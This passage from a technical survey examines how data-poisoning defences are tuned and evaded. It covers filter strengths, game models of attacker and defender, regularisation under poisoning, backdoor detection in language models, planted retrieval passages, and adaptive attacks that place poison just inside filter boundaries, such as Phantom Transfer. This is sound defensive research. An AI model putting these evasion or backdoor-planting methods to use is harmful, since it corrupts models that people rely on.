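Using no filter is best when the poison rate is 5% or less. The next table gives the error added at several poison rates. The last column is for a defender who set the filter expecting 20% poison.

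| Poison rate | Best fraction to remove | Added error at the best setting (points) | Added error with no filter (points) | Added error with p fixed at 13.9% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 8.2 |
| 10% | 6.9% | 8.5 | 10.0 | 9.4 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 11.9 | 20.0 | 11.9 |
| 40% | 20.8% | 15.4 | 40.0 | 16.9 |

The filter set for 20% poison makes things worse at 5%, because losing the clean data it discards hurts more than the protection helps. The exact numbers depend on the curves chosen for the example, but for any pair of curves with the same general shape, the best setting rises with the poison rate.

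For a backdoor, the curve has a different shape. Lelle's language-model backdoors went from rarely working to always working over a narrow range of poison counts. Against an attack like this, a filter could catch twice as much of the poison without visibly reducing attack success, as long as it still left more than the attack needs. As the remaining poison approached that amount, attack success would drop steeply over a narrow range of filter settings. An evaluator who tested two strengths on the same side of the drop would wrongly conclude that strength hardly matters.

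A stronger filter can also make an attack more successful if the extra examples it removes are clean. Li and colleagues found signs of this in ToxicTextCLIP, an attack their filter failed to stop even though it caught 91% of the poison. In a follow-up experiment with one training run per condition, the attack succeeded 81.2% of the time with no filter. Removing only the poison that the filter had detected left the rate at 79.0%, but the full filter, which also removed some clean pairs, raised it to 91.7%. Removing clean pairs at random, with all the poison still in place, raised it to 94.4%. Only removing every poisoned pair stopped the attack, reducing its success rate to 1.6%.

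Some filters have almost no useful setting, because their scores can barely tell poison from clean data. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues introduced gradient matching, the targeted attack that SAGE was tested on, in *Witches' Brew* (2020). They poisoned 4% of CIFAR-10, or 2,000 images, all in one class of 5,000, and then removed the images in that class that an outlier detector scored as most unusual. Removing 10% of the class caught 248 poisoned images on average, against 200 for random picking. Removing 20% caught 467, against 400 for random picking. Removing twice as many images roughly doubled the loss of clean ones and still left more than 1,500 poisoned ones. A different scoring rule can do much better, as SAGE's did against the same kind of attack.

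### When the attacker can respond to the setting

The illustrative curves above are drawn for an attacker who places every poisoned point where it does the most damage without being removed. *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Ou and Samavi, 2019) measured the curve for such an attacker. The experiment used Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails labelled as spam or legitimate, with 3,220 for training and 1,381 for testing. The attacker controlled 20% of the training data and knew the filter's exact strength. The filter discarded points beyond a certain distance from the centre of the data, so the attacker put all the poison just inside that distance. Ou and Samavi trained a support vector machine at each filter strength and recorded its accuracy.

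Filtering reduced accuracy whether or not there was an attack, but the attacker could do more damage with no filter. Under attack, strengthening the filter stopped helping the defender somewhere between 10% and 30% removal. The attacker gained from poisoning at every filter strength.

They describe the situation as a game in which the attacker's gain is the defender's loss:

loss = (damage from the poisoned points that survive the filter) + (damage from the clean data that the filter removes)

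A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither player would want to change on their own. Ou and Samavi argue that a fixed filter strength is almost never part of one:

1. The defender fixes a distance, and the attacker places all the poison just inside it.
2. The defender gains by tightening the filter very slightly, since this removes all the poison and almost no extra clean data.
3. The attacker moves the poison inwards to the new edge, and the defender tightens again.
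4. Eventually the poison sits so close to the centre that further tightening costs more than it saves. The defender now does best by dropping the filter, since the remaining poison does too little harm to be worth the lost data.
5. With no filter, the attacker moves the poison back out to the most damaging positions, and the cycle starts again.

The cycle can stop only if poison stops being useful to the attacker at exactly the distance where tightening stops being useful to the defender. They consider this very rare. Their abstract says they prove that no fixed equilibrium exists, which is a little stronger than what the argument establishes.

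The alternative is to choose the strength at random each time, so that the attacker knows the probabilities but not the outcome. Poison placed far out does more damage if it survives, and it survives only when the defender happens to draw a loose filter. At the equilibrium, these effects cancel:

damage of a point at the edge of a filter × probability that it survives = the same value for every filter strength in use

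Ou and Samavi wrote an algorithm that finds strengths and probabilities with this property while minimising the defender's loss. It gave these results:

| Strengths in the mixture | Fractions removed | Probabilities | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.8%, 15.7% | 51.2%, 48.8% | 85.6% |
| Three | 5.8%, 9.4%, 16.3% | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.4% | 86.1% |

Both mixtures were more accurate than every fixed strength tested. The fixed-strength accuracies appear only as a plotted curve, so the exact gain is hard to state. Mixtures of four and five strengths did about as well as mixtures of three. The two mixtures differ by half a percentage point, or about seven of the 1,381 test emails, which could be chance.

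Both mixtures remove between 10% and 11% of the data on average, so their advantage must come from uncertainty about the strength or from the particular strengths chosen, and the experiment doesn't separate these. The probabilities given to each strength are probably rough, because the two results are hard to reconcile. Under the equilibrium condition, the two-strength result means that a point at the edge of the 15.7% filter does 51% of the damage of a point at the edge of the 5.8% filter. The three-strength result gives 50% at 9.4% and 33% at 16.3%. For both to hold, the damage would have to stay about the same between 9.4% and 15.7% and then fall by a third by 16.3%.

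### What the game leaves out

The model assumes that the defender can estimate the harm from poison and from lost data. Ou and Samavi took both estimates from their own experiments with fixed filters, in which they knew which emails were poisoned. They name this as a limitation. A real defender would need to simulate attacks on similar data and hope that the results carried over.

The model also measures distance from the centre of the clean data, although the defender sees only a mixture of clean and poisoned data. Ou and Samavi argue that a centre computed with a robust method, such as the median, moves little if the share of poison is small. Their own test used 20% poison, which is high for an argument that relies on a small share.

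In the model, the damage from poisoned points that survive the filter adds up. That is reasonable for an indiscriminate attack on a linear classifier, but a backdoor may do nothing until enough poison survives and then work almost every time. If the attacker placed enough poison just inside the 5.8% filter, a defender choosing between the filters at random would stop the attack only by drawing the stronger one, which would happen about half the time. A defender who trains one model and uses it for a year draws only once, so that draw would decide whether the backdoor works for the whole year.

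*Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who collects data in rounds and discards values beyond a threshold each time. It defines a balance point at which the loss from poison equals the loss from discarding honest values, and a rational defender never sets the threshold below it. If there is only one round, both sides act as aggressively as they can, even though both would do better if both held back. If there are many rounds with no known end, the defender can punish an attacker who becomes more aggressive by tightening the threshold in the next round, which gives the attacker a reason to hold back. Because the threshold then depends on the previous round, reporting a single threshold would not describe the strength of such a defence. The model requires a measure of data quality that both sides know.

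A fixed choice can be stable when attacking and defending cost something. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) models a game in which the attacker chooses whether to attack and the defender chooses whether to use a defence. Always attacking and always defending is an equilibrium if the attacker's reward against the defence at least covers the cost of attacking, and the defence saves at least as much as it costs. If attacking costs at least as much as it earns against an undefended system, the equilibrium is for neither side to act. This is compatible with Ou and Samavi's result, because the players here choose whether to act, not how strongly. It suggests that Ou and Samavi's endless cycle depends on both sides being able to adjust freely at no cost.

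### Thresholds that decide the result, and one that seems not to

A filter can work across quite a wide range of settings. In *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) designed filters against Beta Poisoning, which blends examples of one class and labels the blends as another. This produces a tight cluster of poisoned points near the average of the first class. One of their filters therefore flags an example if its average distance to its nearest neighbours is below a threshold. Another flags examples that carry the second label but lie too close to the first class's average. They tested both on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a 20% poison rate, and repeated each experiment five times.

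On both datasets, the neighbour filter caught all the poison and flagged no clean examples when its threshold was between 3 and 5. The filter based on the class average did the same between 5 and 7. Below these ranges, the filters missed much of the poison. Above them, recall stayed high but the filters flagged more and more clean examples. On MNIST this increase was sudden, because the two classes lie far apart and a larger threshold has little effect until it reaches the clean examples. On CIFAR-10, where the classes overlap, it was gradual.

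The same filter could therefore get a perfect score or fail, depending on the threshold. Gulciftci and Gursoy tuned each filter separately before comparing them, so the perfect scores show the filters at their best. They measured only how well the filters found the poison, not how well a model trained on the remaining data performed.

Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) report in *Through the Stealth Lens* that the threshold of their filter hardly matters. They filter the passages that a language model reads before it answers a question, using the model's attention weights, which roughly indicate how much each passage influenced the answer. A planted passage that controls the answer tends to attract far more attention than the others, which raises the variance of attention across passages. The filter repeatedly removes the passage with the most attention until the variance falls below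 the threshold or it reaches a limit on removals, so a lower threshold makes the filter stronger.

Attack success and accuracy under attack stayed roughly stable when the filter's threshold was varied from 10 to 40. The threshold had first been set at 26.2, using questions with no poison. The test used one dataset and one random seed, with the results averaged over several models.

The limit on removals may explain much of this. In the standard experiments, the model reads ten passages, the attacker controls one, and the filter can remove at most one, so the threshold only affects whether the filter removes the top passage or nothing. If a planted passage pushes the variance well above 40, every threshold in the tested range results in the same removal. The number of planted passages had a much larger effect. When the attacker controlled four of the ten passages and the filter could remove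 four, one attack succeeded 32.7% of the time.

The threshold did affect questions with no poison. The next table gives the share of these questions on which the filter removed a passage, for the language model Llama 2.

| Threshold | Multiple-choice news questions | Open news questions | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5% | 15% | 24% |
| 30 | 6% | 20% | 29% |
| 26.2 | 9% | 24% | 36% |
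| 10 | 21% | 38% | 45% |

Losing one genuine passage in ten rarely changes an answer, so Choudhary and colleagues accept a higher false positive rate to miss less poison. Changing their filter's threshold has little effect on attack success, but it does affect the false positive rate.

### Adding noise instead of removing data

After Geiping and colleagues found that filtering barely affected gradient matching, they tried training with noise. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and gradually increased the noise. Bringing attack success below 15% lowered accuracy on ordinary images by more than 20 percentage points. They concluded that strong noise was the only existing defence that could even partly limit their attack.

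That result is from 2020, and the loss of accuracy was specific to the method. In the SAGE experiment, three of the four filters cut the success rate of the same kind of attack to below 15% with a much smaller loss of accuracy, although the two experiments used different training set-ups.

Researchers can compare a defence that adds noise with one that removes data by plotting attack success against clean accuracy, with one point for each setting. They cannot compare the settings directly, because an amount of noise and a fraction of data removed have no common unit. If one defence's curve has lower attack success at every level of accuracy, that defence is better. If the curves cross, the better defence depends on how much accuracy the user is willing to lose.

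## Who chooses the settings, and with what knowledge

A curve of attack success against clean accuracy shows how a defence performs at each setting. A defender has to choose one setting, usually without seeing the curve, because drawing it requires the trigger or a list of the poisoned examples. There are four main ways to choose.

| How the defender chooses | What this requires | Whom it tends to favour | When it is realistic |
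|---|---|---|---|
| Take the published default | nothing | the attacker, if the data differ from those the designers used | almost always |
| Tune on clean data | clean data similar to the real data | the attacker | when the defender has an older or vetted dataset |
| Re-tune on the poisoned data and check against a small trusted set | a few hundred trusted examples | neither side clearly for indiscriminate attacks, the attacker for backdoors | when the defender can vouch for some sources |
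| Tune with knowledge of the attack | the trigger, the target or a list of the poison | the defender | in experiments, or after an incident has exposed the attack |

### Defaults and clean data

A published default reflects the data and attacks that its designers tried. *BaDExpert* (2023), a defence that screens a model's inputs for triggers, reports that the best threshold varies between models and attacks, but that one fixed threshold on CIFAR-10 kept every tested attack below 20% success and lowered clean accuracy by no more than 5%. That result would meet a 20% cut-off for attack success but might not meet a 5% one, and it is not evidence about untested attacks. A default may also be unsuitable for a new dataset. Abad and colleagues list this sensitivity as an open problem and ask for defences that depend less on their settings.

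Some defences can't have a sensible default, because the right value depends on the attack. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reviews 12 earlier defences that pick out suspicious or clean training examples. Nine need someone to set a threshold by hand, either by rule of thumb or from the poison rate, and the other three need clean data. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE, for example, assume a known upper limit on the poison rate. The paper's own method needs no manual threshold. It searches for the split of the dataset that best separates images that keep their predicted label when their pixel values are multiplied by a constant, as backdoored images tend to, from images whose label changes, as clean ones tend to.

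*Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (2019) addresses the same problem by combining several models. Its defence reconstructs possible triggers, and the best value for one of its settings depends on the strength of the attack. When the attack is unknown, the defender runs the defence at several values and combines the results. The combination doesn't necessarily beat the best single value, but the defender doesn't have to guess that value.

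Tuning on clean data is easy when the aim is to limit false alarms. Choudhary and colleagues set their attention filter's threshold this way, using questions with no poison. Tuning on clean data works badly when the aim is accuracy, because every example the filter removes is a good one, so the weakest setting will usually be the most accurate.

### Re-tuning with a small trusted set

Ordinary training settings can also act as defences. *Mithridates* (2023) notes that the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples in each update) affect how well a model learns a backdoor, and it searches for values that keep accuracy high while making the model harder to poison. The penalty on large weights, λ, is another such setting. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues examine what happens when the defender chooses λ after the poison has arrived, in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate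 Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (2021) and a longer study, *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023).

Some researchers argue that earlier work made attacks look stronger than they are by holding the regularisation strength, λ, fixed however much poison the attacker added, when a real defender could notice the damage and change it. Their main example is a 2015 study by Xiao and colleagues, which found regularised linear classifiers very vulnerable to poisoning.

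Their model has two levels. On the lower level, the defender trains a classifier on the clean data D and the poison P together, for a given λ:

w*(λ, P) = the weights w that minimise loss(D and P, w) + (e^λ / 2) × (sum of squared weights)

The exponential keeps the penalty positive for any λ, and λ = −∞ means no penalty. On the upper level, both sides look at the error of that classifier on a small set V of trusted examples. The defender chooses λ to make it small, and the attacker chooses P to make it large:

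min over λ, max over P of loss(V, w*(λ, P))

The attacker's choice therefore affects both the weights and the defender's choice of λ. The 2023 paper also gives a more general version for targeted attacks, in which the attacker and defender evaluate the model on different data.

The trusted set is essential for choosing λ. The usual method, cross-validation, trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, so if the data are poisoned, each held-out part contains poison too.

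In the formula, taken literally, the defender chooses λ first and the attacker responds. A defender who re-tunes λ on the poisoned data moves last. This can't hurt the defender, because the best λ for a given dataset is at least as good as one fixed beforehand. The exact problem is too hard to solve, so Carnerero-Cano and colleagues approximated it with small adjustments to both λ and the poison. The attacks they found may be weaker than the strongest possible one.

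The 2021 paper tested logistic regression, a linear classifier, on three pairs of classes: handwritten 0s and 8s from MNIST, T-shirts and pullovers from Fashion-MNIST, and photographs of dogs and fish from ImageNet. The 2023 paper kept the digits, changed the clothing pair to trousers and pullovers, and replaced the dogs and fish with aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10. It also added neural networks with two hidden layers and about 25,000 or 199,000 parameters. Each 2023 experiment used 5,000 training examples and 500 trusted ones (1,000 for CIFAR-10). The attacker replaced up to 1,750 training examples, or 35%, in steps of 350. The results are averages over ten random splits of the data.

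Both papers compared several ways of setting λ and computed a separate attack against each. They give the errors as plotted curves, which show this pattern for logistic regression:

| How λ was set | Test error with no poison | Test error as poison increases |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, or a very small one | low | rises sharply |
| Tuned on clean data | low | rises sharply |
| Fixed at a very large value | higher, especially on CIFAR-10 | rises slightly or moderately |
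| Learned with the trusted set | low | rises moderately, ending close to the large fixed value |

Learning λ thus gave close to the best result both with no poison, where it matched the value tuned on clean data, and with a lot of poison, where it did about as well as the large value without performing worse on clean data as the large value did. The neural networks showed the same pattern, and regularisation helped them more than it helped logistic regression. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that this is because a more flexible model gives the attacker more ways to move the model's boundary. They left out the clean-tuned value for the networks because searching for it would have taken too much computation.

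The learned λ rose with the amount of poison. In the 2023 experiments it then levelled off, so the penalty offset the poison only up to a point. A small constructed example with 32 training points shows why λ rises. Without a penalty, one poisoned point could move the classifier's boundary a long way, but with a strong penalty the boundary barely moved. The best λ was largest when the poisoned point sat where it could do the most damage. When each layer of the neural networks had its own λ, the values rose faster in the later layers, which suggests that poison affects those layers most. However, separate values gave almost the same test error as a single λ. In the 2023 paper, penalising the absolute size of the weights protected the model about as well as penalising their squares.

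With λ learned, test error was higher with a larger trusted set on the digits and the clothes, but lower on CIFAR-10. One reason may be that the attacker in these experiments also sees the trusted set. A larger set helps the defender choose λ better, but it also lets the attacker design poison that does more damage on new data. Which effect is greater depends on the task.

These results support the claim that testing with a fixed λ overstates the effect of indiscriminate attacks, provided the defender has trusted data. They are weaker evidence that learning λ is the best use of those data. A classifier trained on the 500 trusted images alone might already separate 0s from 8s well. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that more specialised methods could use the trusted data differently. The 2021 paper advises organisations that train on untrusted data to adjust their settings regularly.

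### Whether more regularisation helps

Koh and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that increasing regularisation can make a defender easier to attack. They built their attacks on the Enron emails for a defender with regularisation strength λ = 0.09, then trained the defender's model on the same poisoned data with values from 0.009 to 0.9. When the defender used the filter based on distance to the class centre, test error generally rose with λ. That filter does not depend on the trained model, so it removed the same points at every λ, and the change in error came entirely from the training.

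At λ = 0.009, one of their three attacks produced less than 10% test error, but another still produced 22%. They suggest that defenders might want to use less regularisation than they otherwise would, because a heavily regularised model can't fit both the poison and the clean data, and test error rises when it fails to fit some of the clean data.

Results were mixed with the filter based on training loss, which discards examples that the model fits badly. More regularisation could help, because the filter then caught some poison that it had missed at λ = 0.09. But one attack at first became more damaging as λ rose above 0.09.

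Carnerero-Cano and colleagues say that the two sets of results can't be compared directly because the threat models differ:

| | Carnerero-Cano and colleagues | Koh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | pairs of image classes | emails, as word counts |
| Model | logistic regression and small neural networks | support vector machine |
| Poison | up to 35% of the training data | 3% of the clean data |
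| Filter | none | removes 5% of each class |
| Limits on a poisoned point | any valid image | has to get past the filters |
| What the attacker knows about λ | its value, or how the defender will choose it | assumes 0.09, which may be wrong |
| How the defender sets λ | fixed values, or learned from trusted data | fixed values |

Part of the conflict is only apparent, because Koh and colleagues kept the poison fixed and varied λ without letting the defender choose it. A defender with trusted emails would pick whichever λ gave the lowest error on them, and against this poison that might be a small λ. Their result is therefore compatible with the advice to tune λ on trusted data, but it contradicts the advice to raise λ whenever poisoning seems likely.

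It is unclear whether the best λ still rises with the poison rate when the poison has to pass a filter. The Enron experiment isn't enough to tell, because the attacker planned for λ = 0.09 throughout. Test error at λ = 0.009 may have been lower because less regularisation protects the model, or because the attack was designed for a different λ. The mismatch can't explain the higher error at large λ, where it should also have weakened the attack.

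An experiment that could decide between them would use the same model and data for both claims, for example a linear classifier on Enron and on the dog and fish photographs:

1. Train at several poison rates from 0% to 35%, with and without a filter.
2. At each rate, try the same range of λ, and recompute the attack for each value.
3. Repeat step 2 with one attack held fixed, as Koh and colleagues did.
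4. Let the defender learn λ from a trusted set, once with the attacker able to see that set and once without.
5. Train one more model on the trusted set alone.

If test error still rises with λ in step 2, the mismatch didn't cause Koh and colleagues' finding. If it rises only in step 3, the mismatch explains much of the finding. Comparing the learned λ with and without the filter would show whether having to evade a filter changes which λ is best. Because the two papers write the penalty differently and use data on different scales, the experiment should compare settings by their clean accuracy or the size of the resulting weights, not by λ itself.

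*On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) similarly calls for researchers to optimise a backdoor attack's settings against the defence and the defence's settings against the attack, for instance by looking for an equilibrium between them.

### When the defender can't measure the attack

Learning λ from trusted data works for indiscriminate attacks because the attacker aims to raise the error on ordinary inputs, which the defender can measure on the trusted set. A backdoor barely changes this error, and the defender doesn't know the trigger, so testing on ordinary trusted data can't show whether a setting has stopped the attack.

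The invented filter from the previous section, which faced 1% poison, shows the consequence. Here are the settings that four rules would choose from the same table:

| Rule | Knowledge needed | Fraction removed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest clean accuracy | trusted data | 0% or 0.5% | 95% or 85% |
| Strongest setting that costs at most 1 point of accuracy | trusted data | 2% | 25% |
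| Strongest setting that costs at most 2 points | trusted data | 5% | 5% |
| Lowest attack success that costs at most 2 points | trusted data and the trigger | 5% | 5% |

A defender who sets an accuracy budget and uses all of it can do as well as one who knows the trigger, but only if stronger settings always reduce attack success. They may not, since removing extra clean pairs in the TraceGuard experiments seemed to make one attack more successful.

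The defender can also tune a defence against an attack they create themselves. Lukas and Kerschbaum let the defender use trusted images to plant a BadNets backdoor in their own model. Because the defender knows the trigger, they can measure attack success at many settings and keep the best one that lowers accuracy by at most two points. The researchers ran a separate search for each dataset, type of model and amount of trusted data, then used the chosen settings against all six attacks. The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10 when the trusted images made up 1% of the training set, with one run per result.

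| Attack | No defence | Their own repair | Further training with a weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 3% | 13% |
| A-Patch | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| WaNet | 29% | 4% | 14% |
| Refool | 38% | 3% | 6% |
| A-Blend | 94% | 0% | 45% |
| Adv | 98% | 1% | 64% |

Settings chosen against BadNets also worked well against other attacks when used with the paper's own repair method. With the simpler method, the attack success rate was 13% for BadNets and 64% for Adv, so a result on the attack planted for tuning can badly understate how often other attacks will succeed. The BadNets row is the least demanding test, because the defender tuned against the same kind of attack.

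Researchers now do something similar for language models. *CSO-LLM* (2026), a method for detecting backdoors in a trained model, makes several copies of the suspect model, trains some further on clean data and plants a known backdoor in the others. It then keeps the setting that detects the most planted backdoors while raising false alarms on fewer than one in ten clean copies. If the suspect model already had a backdoor, the poisoned copies have two. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) uses the same procedure, with five clean and five poisoned copies, for backdoors that make a model write needlessly long answers.

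Five clean copies give a rough estimate of the false alarm rate. Even if none of the five triggers an alarm, the true rate could be as high as 45%, by the formula used earlier for zero successes. The copies all come from one model, so they also give little evidence of how often the detector would flag other clean models. Every such method also depends on the planted backdoor resembling the real one.

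### Choosing the setting by its test result

A researcher who has planted the poison can measure attack success at every defence setting and report the lowest rate. This overstates how well the defence works.

First, a paper may report a setting that no defender would have chosen. In the earlier illustration of an indiscriminate attack, the best fraction to remove rose with the poison rate. A researcher who tunes the fraction separately at each rate would usually report less damage than a defender would suffer after committing to one fraction in advance.

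Second, choosing the lowest of several noisy results rewards luck. Suppose a defence has ten settings, and every one of them truly leaves an average attack success of 15%. Let single runs vary with a standard deviation of 5.8 points, as in the voice-command study. The lowest of ten such results lies about 1.54 standard deviations below the true average, if the runs roughly follow a bell curve:

15 − 1.54 × 5.8 ≈ 6%

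The researcher would report about 6% for a defence that leaves 15%, so the defence would appear to pass a 10% cut-off that it fails. Rerunning the chosen setting with new random seeds would remove this error but not the first one. To remove the first, the researcher would have to choose the setting without using the attack that appears in the test.

Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, regard a defence as supervised if its designers tuned it on models poisoned with the same attack or a similar one, because it has learned from labelled examples of what it is meant to find. They also point out that a defender who has models known to be clean may not need the defence at all.

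The same bias can favour attackers. A researcher who tries many versions of an attack against a defence at its default setting, and reports the most successful, has tuned the attack but not the defence.

### Filters that know the attack

Giving a filter full knowledge of the attack is still useful if the result is treated as an upper limit on what filtering can do. The oracle filter in the voice-command study had the most complete knowledge possible, a list of the poisoned examples. The TraceGuard researchers ran the same kind of test on ToxicTextCLIP, the attack their own filter failed to stop. Removing every poisoned pair stopped the attack, so filtering could work against it in principle, and their filter failed because of the poison it missed.

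A filter with a weaker kind of knowledge is given a description of the attack, including its method and target, but still has to find the poison. A failure under these conditions is informative, because a filter of the same kind with less information is unlikely to do better. For instance, Draganov and colleagues gave their filters this information, and the filters still caught less than 6% of the Phantom Transfer poison. A success is less informative, because it shows that the poison differs detectably from the clean data, but not that a defender who has never heard of the attack would know what to look for.

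The limit applies only to the filters tested. A language model that has read a description of the attack may still miss a statistical pattern that another method could find, so its failure doesn't prove that the poison is undetectable. Testing such a filter on other attacks first helps show whether it can use the information. Draganov and colleagues did this, and the informed filters caught all the poison in the other attacks they tried, except that a filter based on word counts missed one attack completely.

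Comparing an informed filter with an ordinary one of the same kind shows how much the missing knowledge matters. If the informed filter does much better, learning more about likely attacks could help the defender. If both fail, a better threshold won't help, and the defender needs a different kind of filter or a defence that doesn't rely on finding the poison. Full knowledge is realistic in one case, when an incident has exposed the trigger. The defender can then search the training data for it, remove the examples that carry it and retrain.

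## Attacks designed with the defence in mind

Filtering is easier when the defender knows the attack. The test is harder when the attacker designs the attack using knowledge of the filter, which researchers call an adaptive attack.

If the attacker ignores the filter, the test mainly measures how conspicuous the poison is. Poisoned points usually do the most damage far from the clean data, so an attacker who expects no filter puts them there, where almost any outlier detector will find them. Koh and colleagues tried existing attacks against their five filters, and none got through. One of the older attacks, even with some of their improvements, raised test error on the Enron emails to only 10.0% against the filter based on training loss. After they redesigned it to get past the filters, the same amount of poison raised test error to at least 23.7% against all five. Someone who tested the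 filters only on the older version would have concluded that they blocked most of the damage.

### The attacker's problem

Let C be the clean data and P the poison. Using the score s and the threshold τ_y from the sanitisation procedure, Koh and colleagues write the attacker's problem like this:

choose P to maximise the test error of the model trained on what the filter keeps

subject to |P| = ε × |C|

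and s(x, y) < τ_y for every (x, y) in P

The last condition means that every poisoned example has to pass the filter. The attacker chooses this constraint because an example that the filter removes usually does no damage. An exact solution is hard to find because the defender computes the scores and thresholds from C and P together, so changing the poisoned examples also changes the boundary they have to stay inside.

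Koh and colleagues simplified the problem by assuming that the filter removes no clean data. They note that this favours the defender, because it leaves out attackers who place poison so that the filter removes especially useful clean examples.

The threshold limits how much damage the poison can do. Write V(τ) for the highest test error that any attacker could cause when the filter uses threshold τ. If the scores and the remaining clean data stay the same, any poison that passes a strict filter also passes a looser one, so

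τ₁ < τ₂ implies V(τ₁) ≤ V(τ₂)

An experiment at one threshold therefore gives only a lower limit on V at that threshold, because a better attack may exist. For example, in Koh and colleagues' tests on MNIST 1–7, with poison equal to 30% of the clean data, one of their attacks added 7.5 percentage points to the test error. An attack that the same three researchers published in 2017 added 39 points with the same amount of poison. If they had tried only the newer attack, they would have greatly underestimated the dataset's vulnerability.

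### Three attacks on five filters

Their main experiments used much less poison, equal to 3% of the clean data. Each filter removed 5% of each class, and the defender then trained a support vector machine on the rest. The main targets were Enron, with 4,137 training emails, and IMDB, with 25,000 film reviews to be classified as positive or negative.

The researchers wrote three attacks that approximate the solution in different ways. The table gives the lowest test error each attack caused across the filters, and how long each took to reach 17% error on Enron.

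| Attack | Enron | IMDB | Time to reach 17% on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 2.9% | 11.9% | – |
| Influence | 18.3% | too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

In the paper's best results, error rose from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. Koh and colleagues report the same figures in the 2022 version, published in *Machine Learning*. A slower version of the influence attack, which keeps updating its estimate of the filter's boundary, reached 13% error on Enron with 1% poison and 21% with 3%.

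The attacks did less damage on the other datasets. With 3% poison, the influence attack raised the error on the dog and fish photographs from about 1% to 8% but barely changed it on MNIST 1–7. The min-max attack also worked on all ten MNIST digits, raising the error from 7.5% to 13.7%.

The attacks got past the filters in two ways. The filters based on nearest neighbours, on a low-dimensional subspace and on training loss adapt closely to the data, so a tight group of poisoned points can pass as normal. The two filters that use class averages are less vulnerable to this, because 3% poison barely moves an average. But that stability also makes their boundaries predictable, so the attacker can place poison just inside them.

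Koh and colleagues proved that, for two-class support vector machines and logistic regression, placing the poison in tight groups need not make it less damaging. If some set of poisoned points produces a given model, the same number of points or fewer can produce that model from only two locations, one in each class. The proof assumes that the region the filter accepts is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes, and that it doesn't change when the poison moves.

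### Success against every filter

Koh and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it significantly increased test error against all five filters, which they ran one at a time:

score of an attack = lowest test error it causes across the filters

The rule represents an attacker who doesn't know which filter the defender will use and has to be ready for any of them. It is strict, since an attack counts as a failure if even one of the five filters stops it. So the 24% on Enron is what a defender would face if they happened to choose the best of the five.

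The same results can be used to judge a filter. The defender commits to a filter and the attacker can then pick any attack, so a filter's score is the highest error that any attack causes against it. An average over attacks would hide the one that gets through. In a table of errors with a row for each attack and a column for each filter, an attack's score is the lowest number in its row, and a filter's score is the highest number in its column.

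Passing all five filters was also a little easier than it sounds. According to Koh and colleagues, their attacks would have been just as effective without the nearest-neighbour and subspace filters, so only the other three constrained the attacker. The result also covers only the five filters tested, none of which looks for examples packed unusually close together. Gulciftci and Gursoy's neighbour filter does, and it might have caught some of the tight groups of poison in these attacks. An attacker who expected that filter would have to spread the poison out, which might weaken the attack or make it easier for the other filters to detect.

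### The 5% setting

Removing 5% of each class could in principle have caught all the poison in these experiments. If all the poison got through, each filter would have removed only clean data, about 5.2% of it.

A setting stronger than 5% might have worked better. The best fixed strength in Ou and Samavi's spam experiment was well above 5%, but their attacker controlled far more of the data, and the best strength usually rises with the poison rate. On Enron, whether a stronger filter would help depends on how quickly V falls as τ falls, and testing this would require designing a new attack for each setting. Reusing poison built for the 5% filter would make stronger filters look more effective than they are, because much of it would lie just outside their boundaries and be removed.

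Testing each filter alone doesn't show whether a combination would work better. Suya and colleagues' results on Enron suggest that combining the two filters based on class averages doesn't help much, since test error still reached 28.8%.

Papers still commonly test a defence at only one strength. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026), which poisons machine-learning malware detectors, tests several filters that each remove the 5% most suspicious examples from each class, and reports that they gave only limited protection. That is fair for the filters at 5%, but it doesn't show whether any of them would have stopped the attack at 10% with an acceptable loss of accuracy.

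### Beyond linear models

The attacks of Koh and colleagues rely on the model reaching the single best fit to its training data. Linear classifiers have a single best fit, but neural networks generally don't, and two networks trained on the same data can end up different. Koh and colleagues point out that poison that works with one random seed might fail with another, and leave open whether their attacks would work on neural networks.

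Filters can fail on neural networks too, as Phantom Transfer shows for language models. Its attacker prepares for filtering by running the defender's likely checks first. Draganov and colleagues told a language model to love a subject, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to ordinary questions. They discarded any answer that matched one of about 100 patterns related to the subject. Another model, which knew how the attack worked, then rated each remaining answer three times, and they kept only those in which it never found any trace of favour towards the subject. These checks play the same role as the condition s(x, y) < τ_y, although the attacker here has no formula for the defender's filter.

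The attack survived all 11 defences tested, including one that had another model rewrite every answer. Except where noted, every example in the datasets was poisoned. Filters such as spectral signatures look for a suspicious minority, and these datasets had no clean majority to compare it with. The result is strong evidence that reading the examples doesn't reveal this kind of poison, but weaker evidence about how a filter would perform on a normal dataset with 3% poison.

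### What evasion costs the attacker

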